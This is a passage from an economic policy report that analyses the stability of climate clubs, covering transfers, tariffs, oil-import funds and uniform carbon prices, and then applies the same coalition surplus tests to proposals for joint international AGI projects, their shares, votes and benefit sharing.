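2. For each outsider, the model compares what its entry would be worth to the paying members with what it would cost the outsider to join.
3. The outsider that offers the best value joins and receives just enough to cover its net cost. This repeats until no worthwhile deal is left.
4. The founders leave if they are worse off than they would be with no club at all.

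These are the results when only the founders pay. The middle columns assume a ratio of 3.

| Founders | World emissions covered | Payments per year, $ billion | Lowest ratio at which the club survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 63% | 66 | 2.9 |
| USA | 67% | 65 | 2.8 |
| USA and EU | 87% | 128 | 2.1 |
| China, USA and EU | 95% | 201 | 1.9 |

A single large founder therefore needs a ratio of almost 3, while two large founders need only slightly more than 2. If new members also help to pay, the USA or the EU can start a lasting club at a ratio of 2.4, and nearly every country joins at a ratio of 3. Net payments at that higher ratio are between $192 billion and $278 billion a year. These low ratios depend on differences between countries, since the ratio would have to be 34 if all 141 were identical.

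Reluctant countries face the usual internal stability test, but founders face an easier one, which compares membership with having no club. This comparison is reasonable for a founder that pays for everything, because the club would end without its money. It is less reasonable when there are two founders. In the runs where damage is proportional to GDP and the ratio is 3, a club founded by the USA and the EU covers 95 percent of emissions. Each founder avoids damage worth 2.8 percent of its GDP and spends 1.7 percent, for a net gain of 1.1 percent. But the EU could also run a smaller club alone, covering 69 percent of emissions, and the USA would then gain 2.1 percent of its GDP without spending anything. As in the four-country group with two beneficiaries, each would prefer that the other pay.

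### Paying outsiders to abate

*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) models a club whose members can pay outsiders to cut emissions without asking them to join. Developing countries have long demanded such payments as reparations for a problem they did little to cause. Dutta and Mateen examine whether the payments could also benefit the countries that make them.

Their model is the simple abatement game with identical countries, so the ten-country example illustrates it. Suppose five countries form a club and abate 5 units each. Together they pay each of the five outsiders 12.5 to abate 6 units instead of 1, which exactly covers the outsider's extra cost minus its own benefit from the extra abatement. Each member's share of the payments is 12.5, and it gets 25 more units of abatement, worth 25.

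| Ten-country example | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, no payments | 11.5 | 15.5 | 12% |
| Two members that pay outsiders | 18 | 25.5 | 36% |
| Five members that pay outsiders | 30 | 49.5 | 75% |

Payments help here even though the countries are identical, because an outsider can cut emissions a little further at low cost and the club values each unit of abatement five times as much as the outsider does.

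A threat to stop all payments if the club falls below a set size keeps the five together. A country that left would then get 21.5 instead of 30. With this threat, Dutta and Mateen find that about half of all countries can form a stable club, however many countries there are, compared with at most three countries without payments. If abatement costs differ, the countries with the highest costs have the most reason to join, since they gain most from having others abate.

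The threat to stop paying outsiders if a member leaves is hard to believe. After one of the five left, the remaining four would get 26 each if they kept paying outsiders and only 14 if they stopped. If they kept paying, the leaver would get 41.5, so it would leave. Dutta and Mateen say their scheme doesn't need the commitment that Carraro and Siniscalco assumed, but members do have to commit to a punishment that hurts themselves. They show that it would be enough for the remaining members to cut their payments without ending them, but even this goes against those members' interests. If clubs of every size paid whatever suited them best, only two countries would stay in. That pair would still achieve three times as much as the usual coalition of three, so paying outsiders is useful even without the threat.

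In a second version, outsiders can make payments too. In the ten-country example, a country acting alone needs 40.5 in payments to raise its abatement from 1 unit to the efficient 10, which the other nine can cover by offering 4.5 each. If all ten countries pay one another this way, the payments cancel out and every country gets 50, as in the grand coalition.

Dutta and Mateen show that one possible outcome is efficient abatement with every country in the club. But if countries make their offers simultaneously, each may offer too little in the hope that others will pay. If they announce their offers one after another, efficient abatement is the only outcome. The club can then be of any size, because countries abate for the payments whether or not they are members. All of this requires binding offers, because each country could save 40.5 by refusing to pay once the others had abated.

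### How a tariff lowers the exit payoff

A tariff makes leaving less attractive without giving members anything extra. In the ten-country example, a member of a five-country coalition gets 17.5 and could get 21.5 by leaving. If each member put a tariff on imports from outsiders, and each tariff cost an outsider 1, a country that left would face four tariffs and get only 17.5, so it would have no reason to leave. This ignores what tariffs cost or earn the members. Six countries could not stay together, because each would gain 7.5 by leaving and lose only 5 to tariffs. To keep all ten together, each tariff would have to cost an outsider 3.5.

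The same tariffs could hold all ten countries together if the coalition set a lower abatement target. A ten-country coalition that maximises its joint payoff abates 10 units per member. If it required only 5, a country that left would gain 8, provided the others kept to the agreement, but lose 9 from their nine tariffs. All ten would therefore stay, and they would close 69 percent of the gap. The five-country coalition also abates 5 units per member but closes only 35 percent of the gap, even before counting the harm its tariffs do to outsiders.

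In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed an agreement whose members adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. Bourany reports in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (2025) that all 15 regions in Nordhaus's model join if the carbon price is at most $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and the tariff is above 10 percent.

### Wide membership or a high carbon tax

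Nordhaus tested preset carbon prices and tariffs, while Bourany looks for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that maximizes world welfare. Countries in Bourany's model trade goods and fossil fuels. Each compares the cost of taxing carbon with the cost of facing tariffs, and countries can leave the coalition alone or in groups.

The gain from dropping the tax and the loss from tariffs both vary greatly between countries. If everyone else kept a tax of $131 per ton and imposed no tariffs, dropping the tax would gain Europe the equivalent of 1.5 percent of its consumption, and Russia and the Middle East close to 4 percent. Being shut out by extremely high tariffs would cost Europe, China and Japan more than 5 percent. Russia, the Middle East and the USA trade less and would lose less. Some of the countries with the most to gain from dropping the tax are therefore among those that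 tariffs would hurt least.

| Agreement | Carbon tax per ton | Members | World welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | $131 | All | 6.5% |
| Best club | $114 | All except some fossil fuel producers | 6% |
| Higher tax | $155 | Mainly rich countries and East Asia | 4.8% |

The best club uses a tariff of 48 percent. It leaves out Russia and some other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria, and cuts world emissions by 38 percent. Lowering the tax from $131 to $114 brings in several countries in South Asia and the Middle East. Bringing in Russia as well would require lowering the tax to about $50, and the world would lose more from the lower tax than it would gain from Russia's membership. The club with a $155 tax cuts emissions by almost as much as the best club but puts the burden on fewer countries.

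The numbers depend on the version of the model. An abstract for Columbia University's *Sustainable Development Seminar* (2025) gives Bourany's later results as a $120 tax and a 90 percent tariff, compared with a $200 tax if nobody could free ride. The list of countries left out is similar, but the club's tax is much further below the ideal than in the earlier version.

A carbon tariff charges imports for the emissions from making them, as the EU's border adjustment mechanism does. Making most goods emits little carbon per dollar of value, so a carbon tariff would have to charge $1,250 per ton to deter countries as effectively as the uniform tariff. If the club had to charge imports the same price as its own producers, as World Trade Organization rules might require, the best it could do would be $45 per ton for both. A tariff of at least 30 percent on oil and gas would bring in even the fossil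 fuel producers at the full $131.

Retaliation has a less predictable effect. If outsiders answer with tariffs a tenth as high as the club's, the best carbon tax falls below $100. If they match the club's tariffs, a trade war becomes so costly for them that a large club threatening 100 percent tariffs can get every country to join, so no country pays a tariff. This result assumes members would go through with a trade war that also hurts them.

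A uniform tariff on non-members would probably also break trade law. Dutta and Mateen note that it conflicts with the rule that countries must treat their trading partners equally. Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, proposes a club whose members commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and whose trade rules for non-members concern carbon-intensive products. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, would make market access depend on carbon pricing. They find that the countries that benefit most from trade agreements also have higher trade-related emissions, so the threat of losing access would affect many of the higher emitters.

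Tariffs can replace payments as a reason to join, but they don't help poor countries. Bourany also tests a fund that shares part of the carbon tax revenue equally among all people in the club. A fund of $300 billion a year would cost rich countries 0.6 to 0.8 percent of their consumption, while countries such as India, Pakistan and Brazil would gain 1 to 3 percent. Yet the best fund size in the model is zero, largely because the model counts a dollar as equally valuable in every country, so moving money from rich to poor does not in itself raise total welfare.

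### Fuel importers that pay for abatement abroad

*How to scale up effective international climate finance by the EU* (Edenhofer, Kalkuhl and Stern, 2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, suggests that large fossil fuel importers pay poorer countries to use less fuel. The importers would gain from a better climate and cheaper fuel, and the proposal needs no tariffs on non-members.

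If a poorer country emits one ton less carbon dioxide by burning less oil, the EU gains about $37 from lower oil prices and only $7.50 from avoided climate damage. The climate benefit is small because cheaper oil leads others to burn more, which cancels 78 percent of the reduction. China's total benefit is about $40, so the EU and China together gain about $85 per ton.

A coalition of the EU and China would tax its oil imports and put the money in a fund. The fund would pay governments in low- and middle-income countries for keeping emissions below a reference level. The tax rate adjusts automatically to whatever is best for the current members as a group:

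| Members | Tax on oil imports | Oil fund per year, $ billion | Benefit per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.9% | 3 | EU $1.50 |
| EU and China | 3.1% | 20 | EU $1.20, China $1.11 |
| EU, China and India | 9.6% | 33 | EU $1.09, China just under $1, India $0.49 |

The last column compares what a country pays with what it would lose by leaving. If China left, the EU would cut the tax and the fund would shrink from $20 billion to $3 billion, so China is better off staying. If India joined too, it would get back only half of what it paid and China would no longer quite break even, so the coalition stops at two members. The EU's response to an exit is easier to believe than the threat in Dutta and Mateen's model, because cutting the tax is in the EU's own interest.

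With similar funds for coal and gas, the EU and China would pay $66 billion a year and cut emissions by 1.06 billion tons, which is about 3 percent of the world total in Bourany's model. The sum falls to $19 billion if governments value the avoided damage at $50 per ton instead of $200. It rises to $210 billion if the EU also counts the benefit of reducing Russia's oil and gas revenue.

### One carbon price for everyone

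*Should We Stop the COPs?*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet (2026), studies how far emissions could fall without leaving any country worse off than it is now. (COPs are the yearly UN climate conferences.) The model covers 69 countries that produce about 80 percent of world emissions. All of them adopt the same carbon price, and the countries that gain compensate those that lose.

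| Goal | Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions | Transfers per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the pledges made under the 2015 Paris Agreement | $70 | 10% | 271 |
| Limit warming to 2°C | $200 | 28% | 1,800 |
| Largest cut that every country would accept | $252 | 35% | 2,400 |

The largest cut would require transfers of about 3 percent of world GDP. Most of the money would go from rich countries to large emitters such as China and India. The USA would pay $335 billion a year, about five times its 2023 foreign aid budget.

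These sums may still be too small to keep countries in the agreement. They leave each country exactly as well off as it is today, so the agreement holds only if everyone returns to current policies as soon as one country leaves. Chander and Tulkens made essentially this assumption. If the others carried on, rich countries such as the USA would gain by leaving. Bourlès and colleagues calculate that if China and the USA left together and the rest continued, the carbon price would fall to $133 and world emissions would drop by only 3.5 percent.

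Cleaner technology would help more than most changes to the payments. If the more carbon-intensive countries emitted 10 percent less per dollar of output, the largest acceptable cut would rise from 35 to 45 percent.

### What governments have promised and paid

At the UN climate conference in Baku in 2024, governments agreed to raise climate finance for developing countries to $300 billion a year by 2035. The target is $1.3 trillion if more private money is included. Edenhofer and colleagues contrast this with the roughly $5 billion a year that flows through the Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund, and $2 billion from voluntary carbon markets. The comparison makes the shortfall look larger than it is, because most climate finance goes through other channels. The OECD counted about $116 billion from rich countries in 2022, much of it loans.

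The Baku goal is larger than the $271 billion in the table and more than four times what the Potsdam proposal would raise, so it is big enough in size alone, at least for modest cuts. But the sums are hard to compare. Recipients keep the transfers in these models, whereas the Baku goal includes loans, which have to be repaid. It also includes money for adapting to climate change, which does little to reduce emissions. No rule ties a country's share to what it would gain by staying out of an agreement, or even to how much it cuts emissions.

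The Just Energy Transition Partnerships come closer to paying for abatement. In 2021 the USA, Britain, France, Germany and the EU promised South Africa $8.5 billion over several years to help it move away from coal. Donors agreed larger packages with Indonesia ($20 billion) and Vietnam ($15.5 billion) in 2022. These too consist mostly of loans and investment.

In March 2025 the USA withdrew from all three, while the other donors stayed. The internal stability test assumes this response, which counts against any scheme that relies on cooperation collapsing after an exit. The withdrawal also shows how little binds a donor to its promise. As Sælen notes, drawing on Finus, payments give members leverage over recipients, which lose money if they stop abating, but weaken members' leverage over donors. A donor that leaves saves its payments as well as the cost of its own abatement.

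Sælen suggests that donors pay into a fund in advance, and that the fund release the money once recipients have cut their emissions. The Green Climate Fund could in principle do this, but governments would have to give up control of far larger sums than they do now.

Donors also need to know whether they got the abatement they paid for. The models mostly assume that they do. Edenhofer and colleagues cite a review of carbon credit projects which found that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real emission cuts. They also warn that governments may do less to cut emissions themselves when foreign money pays for individual projects.

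They prefer to pay governments for national results, as Norway did in Guyana between 2009 and 2015. Norway's payments depended on how much forest Guyana kept across the whole country, and they reduced deforestation significantly at low cost. Norway was the only donor, so it could not rely on others to pay.

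## Proposals for a joint AGI project and what members would receive

A climate coalition cannot stop outsiders from benefiting from the abatement it pays for. States that built an advanced AI system together would have more control over who benefits, because they could decide who may use it and at what price. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several such joint projects. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can, at lower cost. Others aim only to build models close to the best available.

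The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most specific terms in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note that drafts a treaty for a US-led project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a single laboratory for the whole world and a ban on advanced AI development anywhere else. *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), plans a mainly European institution inspired by CERN, Europe's shared particle physics laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and computing power but not enough to keep up with the USA and China on their own.

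| Proposal | Who would join | Who would pay | What members would get | What outsiders would get | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | USA, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others can buy in | Members, in proportion to their shares | Profits, votes, the right to buy advanced chips | If they train no frontier models: some profits, access to some models, AI trade, sovereignty guarantees. Otherwise: no AI-related trade | No terms |
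| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state | Member states (no formula) | An "equitable" share of scientific results and economic gains | Export controls on AI chips | No terms |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and associated states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | The EU, members and companies: €30–35 billion over three years | Votes, access to sensitive models, research spending | Open models, some joint research | Perhaps a minimum commitment, as at CERN |
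| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers (no list) | Members, in money, computing power, data or staff | Cheap, guaranteed access to models; licensing rights | Possible research partnerships | No terms |

### What Intelsat's members received

MacAskill's draft follows the example of Intelsat, the organisation that the USA and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, members invested capital and paid for the satellite service they used. In return they got a share of the profits, free access to all inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies also got contracts in proportion to each member's investment, but only if their bids were competitive on price and quality.

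Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the USA 60.1 percent at the start and never less than 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent from other members, so the USA had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans on their own could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

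European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded they lacked the technology. They accepted terms that favoured the USA in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected them to be in a stronger position. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40 percent and took management of the joint system away from COMSAT, an American company.

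Members' alternatives to Intelsat kept improving as domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there. Because its rules barred price discrimination, it also had to cut prices for poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. Rich countries lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

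The USA would probably have to offer its allies more this time. It could build satellites alone, but it depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought expects this to give allies more bargaining power and perhaps to slow the negotiations.

### Shares and votes in the draft treaty

Under the 2026 draft, the USA would hold 52 percent of the project's shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy another 23 percent. The last 10 percent is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't attacked members or trained very large AI models without permission.

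Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. If the countries in good standing paid nothing for theirs, the investors would cover all the costs and receive 90 percent of the profits. Suppose the project cost $1 trillion, which is what MacAskill expects a single leading training run to cost by the end of the decade. The USA would then pay about $578 billion for its 52 percent, and the other eight founders would pay $167 billion for their 15 percent.

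The reserved 10 percent is the only real transfer in the scheme. Qualifying countries would divide half of it equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would get about 0.9 percent of the profits without investing anything. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9 percent each but would have to invest, which would also get them votes and the right to buy advanced chips.

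Most decisions need a simple majority, so the USA could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to release it and which countries are in good standing.

The two-thirds vote is a weaker check on the USA than its 52 percent share suggests, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 percent for sale, the USA would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, just enough to win a two-thirds vote alone. If the reserved shares carried no votes either, it would have 78 percent. The other founders therefore depend mainly on the rule that six of the nine must agree, which the text of the draft treaty omits. The omission may be an oversight, since Forethought presents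 the note as work in progress that is "almost certainly" wrong in its specifics.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the USA and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill proposes these measures to stop the USA from seizing the project once it has AGI, but they would also make it hard for any departing member to take a working model with it.

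The draft has no withdrawal clause. A country that left would seem to qualify for the benefits of good standing if it trained no large models and attacked nobody, but the remaining members would decide.

### Payment in access

The other proposals reward members mainly with access to AI. Abecassis and colleagues point out that training a model costs the same however many countries will use it, so each new member that contributes lowers the cost to the rest. They project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, and they argue that no bridge power could sustain such spending alone.

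The proposals leave the division of benefits to the founders. All members could share the licensing rights, or each could get rights and access in proportion to its contribution. Either way, members' companies would have guaranteed, cheap access to the models and could build products on them.

How much that is worth depends on how good the models are. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the USA had about 7 percent as much AI computing power as the USA in October 2025. Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that middle powers have failed for years to get anywhere near the frontier, and that even companies close to it see no business case for being second-best. Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up for the lack of computing power with better methods. They also expect that even a failed attempt would leave members with useful data, infrastructure and trained people. But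 they accept that only models competitive with the best would make members less dependent on the USA and China.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose two levels of membership. Full members would pay substantially more and get access to the most sensitive work, along with votes partly weighted by their investment. Partial members would get access only to cloud-based products and less sensitive research. Some research programmes and computing centres would be spread across Europe, so more countries would benefit from the spending.

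What outsiders got would change as the models improved:

1. At first, the institution would publish its models, and outsiders could use them as freely as members.
2. Once models became too risky to publish, it would license them to approved companies in exchange for funding.
3. The most dangerous models would stay on its own computers, and customers would pay to use them.

Petropoulos and colleagues expect revenue that might exceed costs only in the third stage, and they don't say how members would divide it. The three-year budget of €30–35 billion is also modest for a project with these ambitions, given that American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

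They do consider letting the other members suspend a misbehaving member's votes, restrict its access to technology and, for serious breaches such as passing on secrets, expel it. For voluntary exits, they point to CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding and are then in theory free to withdraw.

Members of Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium would give up the most. They would have to prevent all training runs above 10²⁴ operations on their territory, a threshold a thousand times lower than MacAskill's. Many of them would not see the consortium's most advanced research, because under the proposal many countries join the ban but few take part in the laboratory. They would instead share in the laboratory's results. These might start with medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country, followed by economic gains from more general AI. The proposal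 doesn't define an equitable share of either.

States could also take part as investors. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave development to companies but encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them, with safeguards against expropriation. A government that wanted to leave could presumably sell its shares at the market price. The campaign for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would use sovereign and pension funds to build a new laboratory and pay participating AI companies a share of its revenue. The revenue share addresses the fact that private companies own most of the technology governments would be pooling, a problem the other proposals mostly leave for later.

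### Benefits for states that don't build AI

Forethought argues in a related note that the first AGI project could become something close to a world government. Outsiders would then risk losing much more than profit, so Forethought calls for offering them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. MacAskill's draft treaty promises both to outsiders in good standing, partly to give them less reason to steal the model or race to build their own.

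Earlier proposals were closer to development aid. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)* describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool money from its members and from development programmes, then build or buy AI systems for people the market serves poorly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* points out that benefit sharing can also be an exchange, and gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, under which, roughly, countries receive payment for their genetic resources.

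In an AI agreement, the recipients would mainly be selling their compliance. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest making benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. They distinguish three things that states or companies could share:

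- **Resources for building AI**, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. These do most for a country's independence, but they may also help it build dangerous systems.
- **Access to finished systems**, through subsidised prices or models that anyone can download.
- **Money**, from taxes on AI profits, from an international fund that owns shares in AI companies, or from companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

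Money is the most flexible option, since recipients can spend it on anything, and it is the closest to the transfers in the climate models. The options also differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A provider can cut off cloud computing at any time, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. That makes cloud access useful for enforcing an agreement, but a government that had come to rely on it could be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use this dependence for coercion, or could break their promises. They draw a comparison with foreign aid, where only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

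They also consider whether such promises are needed. Prices for AI models have fallen quickly, and people in most countries can already use good ones. A state that expects to buy nearly the same technology on the open market has little reason to accept restrictions to get it.

### What formal models cover

Some technology sharing could make a race to build AI worse. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a lagging state that receives technology gets closer to the leader and is then tempted to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

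For example, suppose winning is worth 100 and racing costs the lagging state 20. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the state expects to lose 10 by racing, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises this chance to 30 percent, the state expects to gain 10 and joins the race. A payment of 15, conditional on staying out, would then keep it out of the race. An unconditional payment would not, because the state could take the money and race anyway.

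This kind of model describes competition between developers. It doesn't calculate which of many states would join an agreement or how they should divide the gains. None of the proposals above includes a calibrated simulation like STACO or WITCH, or an estimate of what each state would get by joining the project and by staying out.

The obstacle is the lack of a payoff for each country in each possible coalition, rather than the number of coalitions. MacAskill's nine founders could form only 502 coalitions of two or more members, compared with 4,083 in STACO. Calculating the payoffs would require estimates of how much AI adds to each country's economy and security, how likely each coalition is to succeed, and how much an outsider could gain or lose. Climate modellers at least have estimates of damage, although these are disputed. For AGI, even the sign of the effect on outsiders is uncertain,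 because a coalition could help them by selling cheap AI to everyone or harm them by using AI to dominate them.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become a joint project between governments. In February 2026, Holger Hoos, who co-wrote the blueprint, and Morten Irgens made a new appeal for a real "CERN for AI" in *CESAER's Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence (2026)*. They want a single research centre with long-term public funding and warn against diluting the idea.

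The closest current effort to a joint AGI project is Project Tapestry, a coalition of institutions testing whether they can develop frontier-scale AI together. The project is still at the planning stage. About 30 researchers and representatives met in Paris in May to plan it, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. The participants include Switzerland's Apertus, India's BharatGen and AI Singapore.

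After a summit between the USA and China in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

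Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies. The USA and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The reported terms of the Paris Call and the US–China talks do not oblige any government to pay into a joint project, share its models or divide the revenue from them.

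## A sharing test for a joint AGI project

Without estimates of each state's payoffs inside and outside a joint AGI project, we can only run the surplus test on invented numbers. The results cannot predict which states would join, but they help show which facts about AGI would matter most.

### Three invented states

Suppose states A, B and C would get 4, 3 and 1 by developing AI alone. Together, A and B would get 10, A and C 6, and B and C 5. All three would get 15. The table gives each state's exit payoff from the full project under three assumptions about what happens to a state that leaves.

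| | Outsiders gain | Outsiders lose | Leavers keep shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's exit payoff | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| B's exit payoff | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| C's exit payoff | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Surplus of the full project | −1 | 9.5 | −1 |

Outsiders might gain because members publish their safety research or hold back from dangerous development. The full project then earns too little to give each member what it would get by leaving, and only pairs are stable. The best pair is A and B. Including the 4 that C gets as an outsider, the three states get 14 in total, which is 86 percent of the way from 8 (no cooperation) to 15 (the full project). But A would get 7 by staying out while B and C cooperated, and at most 7 in a pair with B, even if it took the pair's entire surplus, so it has reason to wait for B and C to cooperate without it.

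Outsiders might instead lose because the members gain a lead in AI and use it to outcompete or coerce them. The full project then has a surplus of 9.5 and is the only stable coalition. If the members split the surplus equally, their total payoffs are 6.2 for A, 5.2 for B and 3.7 for C.

That split is not guaranteed. B and C could keep A in by giving it only 3, although A would get 4 if there were no project. A would accept because, if it refused, B and C would still gain by cooperating without it, and A would get 3 anyway. Leaving with a partner might not help A either. If A got 3, B 8 and C 4, no two of them could do better as a pair.

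Members could protect A by guaranteeing that no outsider would end up worse off than with no project. The exit payoffs would then be 4, 3 and 1, so A would need at least 4 to stay. The surplus would fall from 9.5 to 7, which still leaves plenty to share. Forethought's proposed promise not to use AI to violate outsiders' sovereignty would provide part of this guarantee, if outsiders could rely on it.

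### How spillovers decide the sign

The amount of knowledge that leaks from a research partnership between firms determines whether the partnership helps or harms outsiders, and it also affects who joins. Eyckmans and Finus cite two models in which firms do research together and then compete to sell their products. In Poyago-Theotoky's 1995 model, outsiders can easily copy the inventions, and some firms stay out. In Yi's 1998 model, no knowledge leaks, and every firm joins.

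An AGI project would probably have both effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that developers have an incentive to free-ride on others' investment in safety, as in the climate case. A secret lead in military AI would instead leave outsiders worse off. If members think outsiders will lose with probability p and gain otherwise, the expected surplus in the example is −1 + 10.5p, which is positive when p exceeds about 10 percent. A fairly small risk of being left behind could therefore keep all three states in the project, provided they care only about their average payoff.

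The members can influence the sign by deciding what to publish. Publishing safety research weakens the incentive to join, but it may still be worth doing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes from its exercises that some states and companies should pay for shared safety work even if others free-ride on it.

Yi's model also shows that a coalition of every firm isn't necessarily the best one. The firms coordinate their research but not their sales, so cheaper production makes them compete harder, which can cancel the gains from cooperating. States that shared an AGI laboratory but remained military or commercial rivals could have the same problem. Suppose rivalry reduced the three states' joint payoff from 15 to 9 in the case where outsiders lose. The surplus would still be 3.5, so nobody would leave. But A and B would get 10.5 between them if C were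 outside, so they would do better to keep C out. They could do that only if the project let members refuse newcomers.

### Leaving with what the project has taught

In the last column of the table, a state that never joins is as badly off as before, but one that joins, learns and then leaves does very well. All three states then have reason to join and later leave. If they share the project's payoff in proportion to what each would get alone, 4:3:1, they receive 7.5, 5.6 and 1.9, and each could get more by leaving.

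A small deposit would fix this. If each state put down 0.5 and forfeited it on leaving, the exit payoffs would total 14.5 and the project would have a surplus of 0.5. Splitting the model's encrypted weights between members, as Forethought suggests, would also lower exit payoffs, but a departing state's researchers could still take home what they had learned about building such models.

### Payments and partners

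In any project, as in the climate models, no payments among members can hold together a coalition with a deficit. The failure of conventional sharing rules carries over only in part. When outsiders gain, the 4:3:1 split breaks up the full project, because C gets 1.9 inside and could get 4 outside. When outsiders lose, the same split keeps all three members in, and so would the formula that did badly in STACO, which gives each member its no-cooperation payoff plus a share of the gain. The members of a project that keeps its results from outsiders can therefore choose a sharing rule mainly for its fairness.

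Climate coalitions did best when they combined countries that wanted abatement with countries that could supply it cheaply. Members of an AGI project would complement each other through what they supply, such as chips, chipmaking machines, electricity, money and researchers, and this could help even more than in the climate models. If each of the three states supplied something irreplaceable, any exit would stop the project. Chander and Tulkens had to assume that cooperation collapses after an exit, but here the missing input would cause the collapse. Exit payoffs would then be 4, 3 and 1, which turns the deficit of 1 into a surplus of 7 in the case where outsiders gain.

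Forethought chooses the project's founding members partly on these grounds. It lists threats that could persuade the USA to negotiate: suppliers could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or sell them to China, and governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. It concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. A supplier's exit may also hurt less each year, because machines already delivered keep working, at least until they need parts or service. And if every supplier is irreplaceable, each can demand most of the surplus, which could prevent an agreement.

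The finding that small payments are enough for stability is the least reliable of the climate results. Lessmann and colleagues found that the payments needed were usually smaller than those under conventional permit rules. In an AGI project, the amount would depend on where the revenue arises. Suppose a company in state A earned all 15 units of revenue. If the project makes outsiders worse off, A would have to pass on only 2.5 to keep B and C in. It would have to pass on 4 to leave them as well off as with no project, and 8.8 if the members split the surplus equally. The payment of 2.5 is enough only because B and C would do so badly outside. A could pay partly in discounted access to its models.

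### Renegotiation and penalties

In the STACO model, Weikard and Dellink used renegotiation to hold the grand coalition together at first. They reserved later gains for early members and threatened leavers with a worse agreement. Both methods work only if a member who leaves still needs the others when they renegotiate.

Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, to be replaced by a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. That could be the worst time for the smaller members to negotiate. Europe's governments accepted poor terms in Intelsat because they expected to be stronger when they renegotiated, but a state that controls AGI may no longer need its partners. Members would be safer settling the permanent shares before AGI is developed.

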